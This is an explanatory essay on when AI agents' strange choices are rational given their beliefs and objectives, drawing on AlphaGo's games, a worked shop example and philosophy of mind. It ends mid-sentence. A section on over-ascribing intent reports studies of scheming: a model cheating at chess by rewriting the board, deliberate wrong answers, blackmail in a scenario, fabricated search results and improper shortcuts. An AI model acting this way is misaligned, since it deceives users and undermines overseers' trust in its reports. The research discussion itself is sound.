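# Whether apparently irrational choices by AI agents can be rational given their beliefs and objectives

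## When a choice that looks wrong is still rational

An AI agent is software that acts to achieve a goal, such as winning a game or keeping a shop in stock. In decision theory, its choice is usually called rational if no other available choice is better by the agent's own objective, given what the agent believes. A rational choice can still look foolish to an observer who has different information, wants something different or has misunderstood the situation. Other choices look foolish because they are not rational. Identifying the cause matters because better information helps an agent with false beliefs, but makes an agent with the wrong objective more effective at pursuing it.

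### AlphaGo's bad-looking moves

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. The player with more points at the end wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

Late in game two, AlphaGo made moves that gave up points for no visible benefit, and commentators called them mistakes. Irpan (2016), an AI researcher who posted his thoughts after each game, saw two possible explanations. Either the program's search had failed to detect that the moves hurt its chances of winning, or it had found that they improved those chances, for instance by forcing a sequence of replies that left less to go wrong. He favoured the second because AlphaGo chose moves by their estimated probability of winning, so a larger margin mattered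 only if it made the win safer.

A move that is rational for a player who wants only to win can look like a mistake to someone who assumes the player wants the largest expected margin, and vice versa. Suppose one move leads to a one-point win 90% of the time, another leads to a ten-point win 80% of the time, and every loss is by one point. The first move has an expected margin of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points, and the second has an expected margin of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 points. A player who wants the largest expected margin therefore takes the second move, while a player who wants only to win takes the first because it wins more often.

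The program's eventual win, which Irpan's rule of thumb treats as grounds to suspect a deliberate trade, is weak evidence because a player who is far ahead can blunder and still win. The program's own estimates are better evidence. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that AlphaGo's estimate grew steadily more confident through the second half of game two, while the professionals kept changing their minds about who was ahead. The slack moves may instead have been arbitrary choices. With the win almost secure, many moves may have had nearly the same winning probability, and AlphaGo's objective did not favor those that kept more points. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported DeepMind's explanation that the search in a later AlphaGo teaching tool contained some randomness and might settle on a different move of similar value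 if run again. In either case, the slack moves did little or nothing to reduce AlphaGo's chance of winning, which was its objective.

AlphaGo again gave away points in game four, but this time it lost. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, then Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79. According to the British Go Association, the program had given an extremely small probability to Lee playing there. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's tweets that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well at move 79 and came to the "realisation" of its error only at move 87. He explained that he meant the output of the value network, the part of the program that estimates who will win. That output was about 70% at move 79 and fell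 sharply at move 87, so move 79 fits the description of a sensible choice based on a false estimate.

The moves from 87 onwards need a different explanation, because by then the estimate had fallen. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Kierulf blamed the way AlphaGo looked ahead, pointing to moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily refute. The program's search tried many continuations of each candidate move and combined the results statistically, and in some of those continuations Lee ignored the threat. Suppose a threat leaves a 5% chance of winning if the opponent answers it and a 90% chance if he doesn't, and he doesn't answer in one continuation in ten. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 13.5%, so the threat looks better than a quiet move with a 10% chance of winning. But a professional will certainly answer, which leaves only a 5% chance. Kierulf proposed counting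 the opponent's best reply in such cases instead of averaging over replies.

Irpan's diagnosis was similar but more charitable. AlphaGo had no model of Lee and evaluated moves as if it were playing itself. A program that rates its chances under safe play as poor will choose moves that work only if the opponent blunders, however unlikely that is. He had seen a simple version in his own work, where a noughts-and-crosses program facing two threats at once blocked neither and started a line of its own, since its only chance was to get another turn. On this account, AlphaGo's desperate moves could have been reasonable gambles against the opponent its search assumed, though not against Lee. Irpan also thought that explanations of the collapse would always be guesswork, because each move resulted from millions of evaluations by a neural network that nobody could readily interpret. So although there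 is good evidence that AlphaGo's estimate at move 79 was false, the cause of its later moves is not well established.

In game five, AlphaGo made another apparent blunder when it exchanged move 58 for Lee's 59 and a group of its stones died. Fan, Gu and Zhou, in *Challenge Match*, a commentary that DeepMind hosts, called the choice foolish by the human standard of seeking the best move. But they found in the program's data that its estimated win rate had barely changed, and concluded that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game four. A steady win rate is not enough to support that conclusion, since the estimate was also high at move 79 of game four, just when the program was going wrong. The later moves do support it, because the dead stones became useful a few moves later and the win rate climbed past 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144, without the sudden drop seen in game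 four.

### Acts, states, credences and utility

Decision theory gives these judgements an exact form. The *acts* are the options open to the agent. The *states* are the ways the world might be that bear on how the acts turn out. A *credence* is the probability that the agent assigns to a claim, here to the claim that a given state is the true one, and the credences over all the states add up to 1. A *utility* is a number for how good the result of an act in a state is, by the agent's objective. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, with each state weighted by the agent's credence in it:

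$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

An act is *subjectively rational* when no other available act has a higher expected utility, calculated from the agent's own credences and objective. If several acts tie for the highest expected utility, all of them are subjectively rational. When the act affects which state comes about, as a Go move affects who wins, the calculation uses the agent's credence in the state conditional on the act, $P(s \mid a)$.

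If a win has utility 1 for AlphaGo and a loss has utility 0, the expected utility of a move is the probability of winning after it, regardless of the margin. The value network's output, together with the search results, serves as a credence, whether or not the program has beliefs in the way a person does.

*(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), found no unified account of what makes an agent rational. Some researchers require correct reasoning, while others require only good behaviour, which is easier to observe. Perfect rationality, which means maximising expected utility with every action, is unachievable in most environments, so much of the field uses standards that allow for limited computing power. Expected utility is still the reference point for those standards.

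### Four standards for one choice

In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Williams held that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has one. Yet if he does drink it, his desire and his belief explain the act as something done for a reason. We don't need to assume that he likes petrol or reasons badly.

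His choice fails the most obvious standard, a good outcome. Whether it was rational given the evidence depends on details that Williams's story leaves out. If the petrol came in a sealed gin bottle, the man believed what a careful person would have believed. If it reeked, he should have noticed. His choice was rational given his actual beliefs in both versions, since mixing gin with tonic is how one makes a gin and tonic. A man who ignores the smell of petrol is still irrational, but his mistake is in how he formed the belief, so reasoning better from belief to action would not save him.

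An agent that acts for somebody else can also be judged by its *intended objective*, which is what its designers and users wanted it to pursue. Its choices may serve a different one. Suppose a customer asks a barman for a soft drink, and he pours gin because he wants to sell more gin. He knows what is in the bottle and his reasoning is sound, but the customer still has grounds for complaint. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make a related argument that language models, the systems behind chatbots, appear irrational because people judge them by metrics other than the goals developers trained them for.

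Stated for any agent, the standards are:

- Outcome: the act turned out at least as well as the alternatives would have.
- Evidence: the act was best by the agent's objective, given the credences that the available evidence supports.
- Own beliefs: the act was best by the agent's objective, given the credences it actually had. This is subjective rationality.
- Intended objective: the act was best by the objective that the designers or users wanted, given the agent's actual credences.

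### A stock-ordering agent

A shop uses an agent to decide whether to order a batch of some product. If demand is high, the order gains 200. If demand is low, it loses 100. Not ordering gains and loses nothing. Past sales support a credence of 0.8 in high demand, and the owner wants the highest expected profit. Ordering is then worth

$$0.8 \times 200 - 0.2 \times 100 = 140$$

and the agent declines. To the owner this looks like a plain error, but at least two quite different agents would be right to decline by their own lights.

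The first agent has the same objective as the owner but a different credence in high demand. If that credence is $p$, the expected value of ordering is $200p - 100(1-p) = 300p - 100$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 1/3. An agent with a credence of 0.25, perhaps because it read last year's sales file by mistake, expects to lose 25 by ordering.

The second agent accepts the credence of 0.8 and cares more about losses. Suppose it counts each unit of loss $\lambda$ times as heavily as a unit of gain. Ordering is then worth

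$$0.8 \times 200 - 0.2 \times 100\lambda = 160 - 20\lambda$$

to it, and this is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 8. An agent with a weight of 10 puts the order at −40 and declines. Better sales data that confirmed the figure of 0.8 would leave its choice unchanged.

Both departures can be smaller if they occur together. The agent declines when $\lambda > 2p/(1-p)$, so the threshold falls from 8 to 3 when its credence is 0.6. A somewhat pessimistic and somewhat cautious agent, with $p = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 3.5$, therefore values the order at 120 − 140 = −20 and declines. Correcting either its credence or its weight would be enough to make it order, so an investigator looking for a single cause could find either one and miss the other.

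The table compares four versions of the agent on the four standards. The last version has the right credence and objective but swaps the two probabilities in its calculation, getting 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100 = −40.

| The agent's choice | Outcome | Evidence | Own beliefs | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders at credence 0.8; demand is low | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Declines at credence 0.25; demand is high | fails | fails | passes | passes |
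| Declines at credence 0.8 with loss weight 10; demand is high | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Declines at credence 0.8 after swapping the probabilities; demand is high | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The outcome column is the least informative. Judged by outcome, the agent that did everything right but had bad luck looks wrong. If demand had been low, all three agents that declined would have looked right, and low demand happens one time in five if the sales data are sound.

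### Candidate explanations

An observer who sees only that the agent declined has five kinds of explanation to consider, and more than one may hold at once.

The agent may be acting on a false belief. It may have read the wrong file, drawn a bad inference from the right one, or misunderstood how demand behaves. AlphaGo, for example, wrongly estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79 of its fourth game against Lee Sedol.

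The agent may have a different objective. It might weight losses heavily, for example. Or its developers might have rewarded it for keeping the warehouse tidy, in which case it would turn down good orders all year. Winning without regard to margin also looks like a different objective to a spectator who counts points, but it was the objective DeepMind intended.

An agent's planning is faulty when its beliefs and objective are sound but it chooses an action that does not follow from them. The agent with the swapped probabilities plans badly, and so did AlphaGo in game four if Kierulf is right about the threats.

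Chance can also produce a choice that looks wrong. Developers often have language models pick each word by a weighted random draw, so an agent that orders 99 times in 100 will occasionally decline for no reason. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi mention learning systems that deliberately take random actions to explore, giving up some reward now to get more later. A random pick between two moves of equal value is not an error, but a random refusal here loses an expected 140.

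Lastly, the observer may have misread the problem. Suppose the supplier will hold its price until tomorrow, and the agent knows that tomorrow's figures will show whether demand is high. Waiting and ordering only if demand is high is worth 0.8 × 200 = 160, which is 20 more than ordering today. An agent that declines to order today then has the correct credence, the owner's objective and sound arithmetic, but the owner has overlooked the option of waiting. The owner could also have the payoffs wrong, for example if losing 100 this month would mean missing the rent and closing the shop. Commentators in Seoul made this kind of error when they judged the end of game two by the points AlphaGo gave away.

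## What rational-choice and intentional explanations claim

Suppose the shop's owner discovers that the agent read last year's sales file, and concludes that it declined the order because it expected to lose money. That is a rational-choice explanation. It accounts for an act by showing that, by the agent's own objective and beliefs, nothing else the agent could have done was better. An explanation of this kind has four premises:

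1. The agent had a certain objective. Here it wanted the highest expected profit.
2. It held certain beliefs. Here its credence in high demand was 0.25.
3. Given that objective and those beliefs, no other available act was better.
4. The agent acted for that reason.

The owner can check the third premise by arithmetic. The other premises are claims about how the agent works, and they need evidence.

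### Appropriate acts and actual acts

In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers argued about whether explanations of this kind are complete. William Dray held in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that a historian explains an action by reconstructing the person's deliberation until the reader can see that the action was the thing to do in the circumstances as the person saw them. On his view, the historian doesn't need a general law about how people behave.

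Carl Hempel objected that such a reconstruction shows only that the act was appropriate. People often fail to do what is appropriate, so the reconstruction alone gives no reason to expect that the person did it. Hempel therefore added the premise that the person was a rational agent at the time, meaning disposed to do what was appropriate in the circumstances. He treated this premise as a factual claim that could be false. It is false for the shop agent that swapped the two probabilities and so declined an order that its own objective and beliefs favoured.

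Karl Popper, in an essay first published in 1967, gave the name "rationality principle" to the assumption that people act appropriately to their situation as they see it. He admitted that the principle is false, giving the example of a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. But he advised social scientists to keep it and, when a prediction fails, to start by revising their account of the person's aims and information, because they would learn more from that than from deciding that the person was irrational.

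Popper's advice would have helped the spectators in Seoul during game two, when AlphaGo's aim explained its slack moves, but it could have misled them in game four. If Kierulf is right that the fault lay in the program's search, someone who kept revising AlphaGo's supposed aims and information to explain moves 87 and 161 would never have found it. It is sensible to examine an agent's aims and information first, but an investigator also needs to know when to stop revising them.

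### Reasons that fit but do not explain

The fourth premise can fail even when an act is appropriate and the agent does it. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson analysed a reason as a want together with a belief that the act will help satisfy it. An agent can have such a reason for an act but do it for another reason. Someone may want exercise and believe that walking to work provides it, yet walk today only because the buses are on strike. Davidson argued that the want and the belief explain the act only if they caused it.

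Suppose the shop's software also refuses any order above a spending cap, and this order exceeds it. The agent had already read the wrong file and formed its credence of 0.25, but the program checked the cap first and never compared the expected profits. The first three premises hold and the fourth is false. If the owner supplies the right file, he corrects the agent's information, but the shop still won't get its stock.

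A counterfactual test, which reruns the agent with one feature of its situation changed, can mislead in such a case. If the file is corrected but the cap stays, the agent still declines. It also declines if the cap is removed but the file stays wrong, because it now compares the profits and expects a loss. Each test on its own suggests that the changed feature made no difference. The agent places an order only when both features are changed, and the owner then needs the program's log to learn that the cap stopped the original order.

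Davidson later found that causation is not enough either. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could be rid of both by loosening his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused him to let go, but he did not let go intentionally. The want and belief must cause the act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

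### What Romeo's choice reveals

Economists often read preferences directly from choices. If someone takes the apple when a pear is also on offer, they say the choice reveals a preference for the apple. The philosopher Daniel Hausman used Shakespeare's Romeo to show that this method leaves out the chooser's beliefs. Romeo finds Juliet in her tomb, takes her for dead and drinks poison. But she is asleep and will soon wake, so his real options are to die or to live with Juliet. An observer who knows this and reads his preference from his choice must conclude that he would rather die than live with her.

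The conclusion is absurd because Romeo believed he was choosing between dying and living without Juliet. His choice shows how he ranked the options he thought he had, so an observer must know his beliefs before inferring anything about his preferences.

The inference also runs in the other direction. Let $q$ be Romeo's credence that Juliet is alive, and suppose that life with her has a utility of 1, death 0 and life without her −1. Living is then worth

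$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

and he prefers death only if $q$ is below 1/2. An observer who knows the utilities can infer that Romeo thought Juliet at least as likely to be dead as alive. One who knows instead that he was sure of her death can infer that he did not prefer life without her to death. An observer who knows neither cannot even rule out that Romeo knew she was asleep and wanted to get away from her.

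### Which choices a belief can justify

Suppose the observer does know the objective. Some choices then make sense under at least one set of beliefs, and others make sense under none. Take three acts whose utilities depend on which of two states is true:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

Act C is never the best choice in hindsight, because A does better in state 1 and B does better in state 2. But if $p$ is the agent's credence in state 1, the expected value of A is $3p$ and that of B is $3(1-p)$, while C is worth 2 in either state. C is at least as good as A when $p \le 2/3$ and at least as good as B when $p \ge 1/3$. An agent with a credence between 1/3 and 2/3 is therefore right to choose C, even though an observer who judges by results will always fault that choice.

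If C instead yields 1 in both states, no belief justifies choosing it, because either A or B has an expected value of at least 1.5 whatever the agent's credence. Neither A nor B is better than C in both states, since A yields less than C in state 2 and B yields less in state 1. But an agent that tossed a fair coin to choose between A and B would expect 1.5 in each state.

An act is *strictly dominated* when another act, or a random mixture of acts, has a higher expected utility in every state. If there are finitely many acts and states, and the choice of act does not affect which state is true, then an act is optimal under some belief exactly when it is not strictly dominated. Abraham Wald proved closely related theorems about statistical procedures in the 1940s, and David Pearce (1984) proved a version for games.

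One half of the result follows from taking averages. If a mixture beats C in every state, it also beats C on average, whatever weights the agent gives to the states. The mixture's value is an average of the values of its acts, so at least one of those acts must also beat C on average.

For the other half, we can plot each act as a point, with its utility in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its utility in state 2 on the vertical axis. The acts and their mixtures fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. When C pays 2 in each state, no point of the triangle lies both above C and to its right, so a line can pass through C with the whole triangle on or below it. All points on a line of slope $-p/(1-p)$ have the same expected utility for an agent with credence $p$, and points below the line have less. C is therefore optimal for the credence that matches the line's slope. The line through C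 can have any slope from −1/2, where it runs along the edge to B, to −2, where it runs along the edge to A. These slopes correspond to credences of 1/3 and 2/3, the same limits as before. When C pays only 1 in each state, it lies below the edge from A to B. Every downward-sloping line through C then has part of that edge above it, so C is not optimal for any credence.

The word "strictly" matters because an option can be optimal under some belief even when another option is never worse and sometimes better. If the shop's supplier holds its price until tomorrow, waiting gains as much as ordering today when demand is high and avoids the loss when demand is low. Ordering today is still optimal for an agent certain of high demand, because the two options tie, but waiting is better for an agent whose credence in high demand is below 1.

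The result shows when a false belief could fully explain a strange choice. If the choice is strictly dominated under the objective an investigator assumes, no mistake about which state is true can explain it. Either the agent had another objective, planned badly or acted at random, or the investigator has misread the problem.

That last possibility is hard to exclude. Suppose the shop's agent pays 110 for goods that another supplier sells for 100. If both suppliers will certainly deliver, paying 110 is strictly dominated for an agent that wants profit. But the agent may suspect that the cheaper supplier is a fraud, a possibility the investigator left out of the list of states. By adding states, an investigator can make almost any choice count as rational, if they are willing to attribute increasingly odd beliefs to the agent.

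The test is also easy to pass. An act passes if some credence would justify it, even if the agent had a different credence or had no evidence for its own. If the investigator may also choose the objective freely, every act passes, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. In games, where the states include the other players' choices, analysts can make the test stricter by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies.

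### Dennett's three stances

A rational-choice explanation requires an objective and a set of beliefs, and an observer cannot see either. In work that began with *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people ascribe them in practice. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as when working out where a thrown ball will land. The *design stance* requires only knowing what the thing is built to do and assuming that it isn't broken. Most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what serves its desires, given its beliefs.

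All three stances are possible with AlphaGo, but nobody could predict its next move by tracing the currents in its processors. An engineer who knew its design could predict the move by repeating the search, which amounts to running the program again. A Go player can assume that the program wants to win and sees what a strong player would see, and so expect it to answer a threat to a large group of its stones. This prediction takes little effort, but it fails if the program misjudges the position.

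In Dennett's intentional stance, an observer works out what an agent ought to believe, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. The observer then predicts that the agent will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. An observer who takes this stance toward the shop's agent will expect it to believe the sales figures, want profit and therefore place an order.

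When the agent declines, the observer can revise the ascribed beliefs or desires and try again. But Stephen Stich, another philosopher, objected that people have many irrational beliefs and make many bad inferences, which a method that assumes rationality cannot describe. In reply, Dennett discussed a boy at a lemonade stand who charges 12 cents a glass, takes a 25-cent coin and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. The boy may believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that he has handed over 13 cents, or that the coin is worth 23. Each belief would make the act rational, but each also implies other mistakes that he may never make. Dennett thought that the question of exactly what the boy believes may have no good answer. To explain the slip, one has to drop to the design stance and ask how he does subtraction.

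Dennett concedes part of Stich's point. The intentional stance is good for detecting that something has gone wrong, because we can compare what the agent does with what the stance predicts, but it is much less useful for describing the fault.

### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson reached a similar position by asking how anyone can understand a stranger's words. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagined that a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. The two kinds of boat differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may know what a yawl is but have misjudged the mast's position, in which case his belief about the boat is false. Or he may have seen the boat correctly and use the word "yawl" for ketches, in which case his belief is true.

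An interpreter can resolve this difficulty with the *principle of charity*, the assumption that the speaker is right about most things and mostly consistent. Davidson held that interpretation requires this assumption, because someone who took a speaker to be wrong about nearly everything could not work out what any of the words meant. We can recognize an error only when most of what the speaker says makes sense. If your companion seems to misdescribe one boat in the harbour but describes all the others accurately, including where their masts are, he is probably using one word in an unusual way.

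Charity applies to agents as well as to speakers, but an interpreter who takes it too far will mistake a blunder for a deep plan. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed an alternative, the principle of humanity, under which the interpreter ascribes the beliefs and desires that a person would intelligibly have in the speaker's position, including the kinds of mistakes people make. This rule helps less with AI systems, since their mistakes need not resemble ours. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that assumptions drawn from reasoning about people may not transfer to language models, and that the motives behind a model's behaviour may involve concepts alien to humans.

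### When beliefs and desires improve a prediction

One can take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett joked that the lectern in a lecture hall might believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but anyone could have predicted that without ascribing a belief or desire to it. The stance adds little more for a thermostat. One can ascribe to it a belief about the temperature and a desire to keep the room at 20 degrees, but knowing that it switches the heating on below 20 is just as useful.

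Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, made the requirement more exact. Explaining a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires works well when the explanation is accurate, is simpler than its rivals, and covers many situations that could have arisen but did not.

After the shop's agent has refused one order, the rule "it declines orders" predicts its behavior as well as any explanation based on its beliefs. Suppose the agent wants profit and has a credence of 0.25 in high demand. It should then accept an order that gains 400 if demand is high and loses 100 otherwise, since the expected profit is 0.25 × 400 − 0.75 × 100 = 25, and keep declining the order that gains 200. Other situations matter because the simple rule is wrong if the agent behaves this way in them.

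A better rule, which still doesn't mention beliefs, is that the agent accepts an order when the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss. The owner can test this rule against the belief-based explanation by giving the agent the correct sales file. If the agent works out its credence from the file, the credence should move to 0.8, and the agent should start accepting orders whose possible gain is only slightly more than a quarter of the possible loss. An agent with the fixed rule will keep using the same threshold. Ascribing a belief to the agent is worthwhile when it predicts changes like this one, which a list of past decisions would not predict.

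### Beliefs and desires in language models

A language model learns to predict text, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Whether belief-and-desire explanations suit such a system is disputed. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, starts by observing that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe our listener may know the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models can have the kinds of intention that would give their words literal meaning.

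*Interpretationists*, like Dennett, hold that a system believes or desires something if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of a system with that belief or desire. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a view of this kind in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung 2026) describes them as favouring the ascription of beliefs and desires that best combines accurate prediction, precision and ease of use. These criteria can conflict. For example, ascribing a separate desire for every prompt would be more precise than saying that the model wants to be helpful, but too unwieldy to be useful.

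In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder uses a theorem of Leonard Savage to connect the idea to decision theory. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities, which can be called its beliefs. This definition does not require the agent to store the probabilities anywhere.

According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, representationalists take a belief or desire to be an internal state that carries information, has content that can be assessed, and can cause the system to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argued that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for having representations, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act to count as having beliefs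 and desires.

In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein argued that interpretationists treat beliefs as real, not pretend. On his view, beliefs and desires exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as geologists accept that tectonic plates exist because the best theory of the geological data includes them. The blog's author replied that geologists treat plates as things that cause earthquakes, and wondered whether one can infer causes in the same way without positing anything inside the system. This is Davidson's problem again, since an interpretation may fit everything a model does without identifying what made the model do it.

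Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by calling the models quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These states satisfy the interpretationist's definition, whether or not they are beliefs and desires in some deeper sense. Quasi-beliefs are enough for an observer to say that a choice was the best one given what the agent took to be true, and the observer does not have to decide whether the model is conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) urges more caution about consciousness than about knowledge, beliefs and desires, because ascribing consciousness carries much heavier metaphysical commitments.

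### The case against over-ascribing intent

Researchers can define belief and still apply the term too freely. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that this had happened in studies of AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned objectives. They compared these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to make sentences until Herbert Terrace, who ran the project, reviewed the video recordings and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange. A simpler hypothesis, that he kept signing until food arrived, explained the data.

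In one study, researchers asked language models to play chess against a powerful program. OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues, who use the study as an example, accept that it often cheated. But the researchers also defined hacks to include merely unexpected moves, reasoning that an agent making one intentionally might be trying to confuse its opponent. An intention to confuse would make a bad move rational, but so would many other intentions, and the model may simply have played badly.

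In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models can hide their abilities, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same. Summerfield and colleagues also considered experiments that give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut itself down. They suggested testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the first experiment is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

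Some of the simpler hypotheses in these cases also attribute beliefs or desires to the model. "It was following instructions" ascribes an objective to it, and even "it played badly" makes most sense if the model was trying to play well. The argument therefore counts more against particular ascriptions than against the intentional stance itself. Later cases support this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a model's alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation, and several of those explanations concern what the model believed about its situation. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results, it had apparently mistaken the real ones for a kind of attack it had learned in training to ignore.

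### Role-play

Another doubt is whose beliefs and desires the observer has found. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) described a chatbot as a system that plays a character. It can draw a vast range of characters from the novels, screenplays, interviews and other text it was trained on, and the prompt and the conversation so far determine which one it plays. Berger and Dung illustrate the idea with Hamlet, who kills Polonius because he believes him to be Claudius. The explanation is correct, but the belief is Hamlet's and not the actor's.

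Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example of how a model might come to represent such beliefs. A model trained only to predict text was given a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Anthropic argues that to write this, the model had to keep track of what each character believed and wanted, although that does not imply that the model itself wanted the job.

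Summerfield and colleagues say the same of a model that resorts to blackmail in an invented scenario. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed his own desires, and his performance is a poor guide to what he will do after the show. But while a model stays in a role, the character's beliefs and objective predict what it does, and a blackmail letter can do the same damage whether the desires behind it are the model's or the character's. If the setting changes but the incentives remain, an agent with a lasting objective should keep pursuing it, while a role-player may drop the objective along with the character.

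Some evidence favours the role-play view. Berger and Dung describe an experiment by Gilg (2026), who found an internal signal that appears to track how much a model likes a task. When the model played its usual assistant, the signal was strong for mathematics and weak for writing a fraudulent email. When it played an evil character, the signal became strong for the email. Berger and Dung also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026), in which a signal that tracks whether a claim is true changed with the character. They argue that if every candidate for a belief or desire changes with the character, this supports the view that only the characters have beliefs and desires.

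Chalmers reportedly holds that a model which never dropped its character would have that character's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, because calling its behaviour role-play would no longer change any predictions. How constant a character has to be is an open question. Another reply drops the assumption that each model has a single set of beliefs. Goldstein, in his comment, treats each conversation as a separate agent, and Chalmers likewise ties his quasi-agents to threads of conversation. On this view, a model that plays a cautious clerk in one conversation and a swindler in another is no more contradictory than two people who disagree.

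### A belief at one word and not at the next

Treating each conversation as an agent doesn't help if the beliefs are inconsistent within a single conversation. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and runs a new computation for each token. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that a model is "split-brained", so that it has a belief at one token but not at another. One part of the network might also drive an action while another part represents the action as wrong.

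Suppose an agent writes "this file may be last year's" in its reasoning, then places an order that makes sense only if the file is current. A person who did this would have forgotten, changed their mind or acted against their better judgement. In a model, the process that produced the warning may have played no part in producing the order. There would then be no single credence for the observer to put into the expected-utility formula, which would undermine the second premise of a rational-choice explanation.

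In response, the post follows the spirit of the intentional stance and defines a motive without reference to any particular token, as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. Its case study is a model that appears to avoid tedious work. If the model takes improper shortcuts less often as an experimenter reduces the amount of work, then avoiding work is a motive in this sense.

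The definition captures much of what Davidson meant by "because", since an experimenter can change the factor and see whether the behaviour changes. If no simple factor predicts a model's behaviour across contexts, the model had no motive in this sense, even if a story makes sense of one episode.

But the definition works better for objectives than for beliefs. An experimenter can infer an objective from behaviour over a hundred runs, whereas a judgement about what an agent knew concerns one moment in one run. This matters most for a *knowing violation*, an action that an agent takes although it recognises that its user or developer would not want it. An experimenter may establish that a model tends to avoid work, and that it can correctly say, when asked, that its user would object to a shortcut. Neither finding shows that the model recognised this when it took the shortcut, or that recognising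 it had any influence on the choice.

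## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from objectives

A longer record of choices can rule out some explanations of the shop agent's refusal. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 100 if demand is low and loses 100 if it is high. If the agent declined the order because its credence in high demand was only 0.25, it will expect to gain 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 and accept the bet. If it declined because it counts losses ten times as heavily as gains, and its credence in high demand was 0.8, it will value the bet at 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1000 = −780 and refuse. But some agents with different beliefs and objectives make the same choice on every such bet.

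### Two agents that accept the same bets

A pessimistic agent assigns high demand a probability of 0.2 and values money equally whether demand is high or low. An optimistic agent assigns high demand a probability of 0.8, but values money a quarter as much as the pessimistic agent does when demand is high and four times as much when demand is low. These values can be reasonable, since a small sum may matter a great deal to a shop struggling through a slump.

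Take any bet that pays $x$ if demand is high and $y$ if it is low, where either amount may be negative. The pessimistic agent values it at

$$0.2x + 0.8y$$

and the optimistic agent values it at

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{4}x + 0.2 \times 4y = 0.2x + 0.8y.$$

The two agents put the same value on every bet about demand, including the stock order, which both value at −40. The owner therefore cannot learn which agent he has by offering it such bets. If the agents learned from sales figures that the chance of high demand was 0.8, the pessimistic agent would place the order, because it orders at any credence above 1/3. The optimistic agent would still decline, because it needs a credence above 8/9.

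The numbers are not special. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general construction. Replace the agent's credences $P$ with any others, $Q$, that give every state some probability, and rescale the utilities in each state to compensate:

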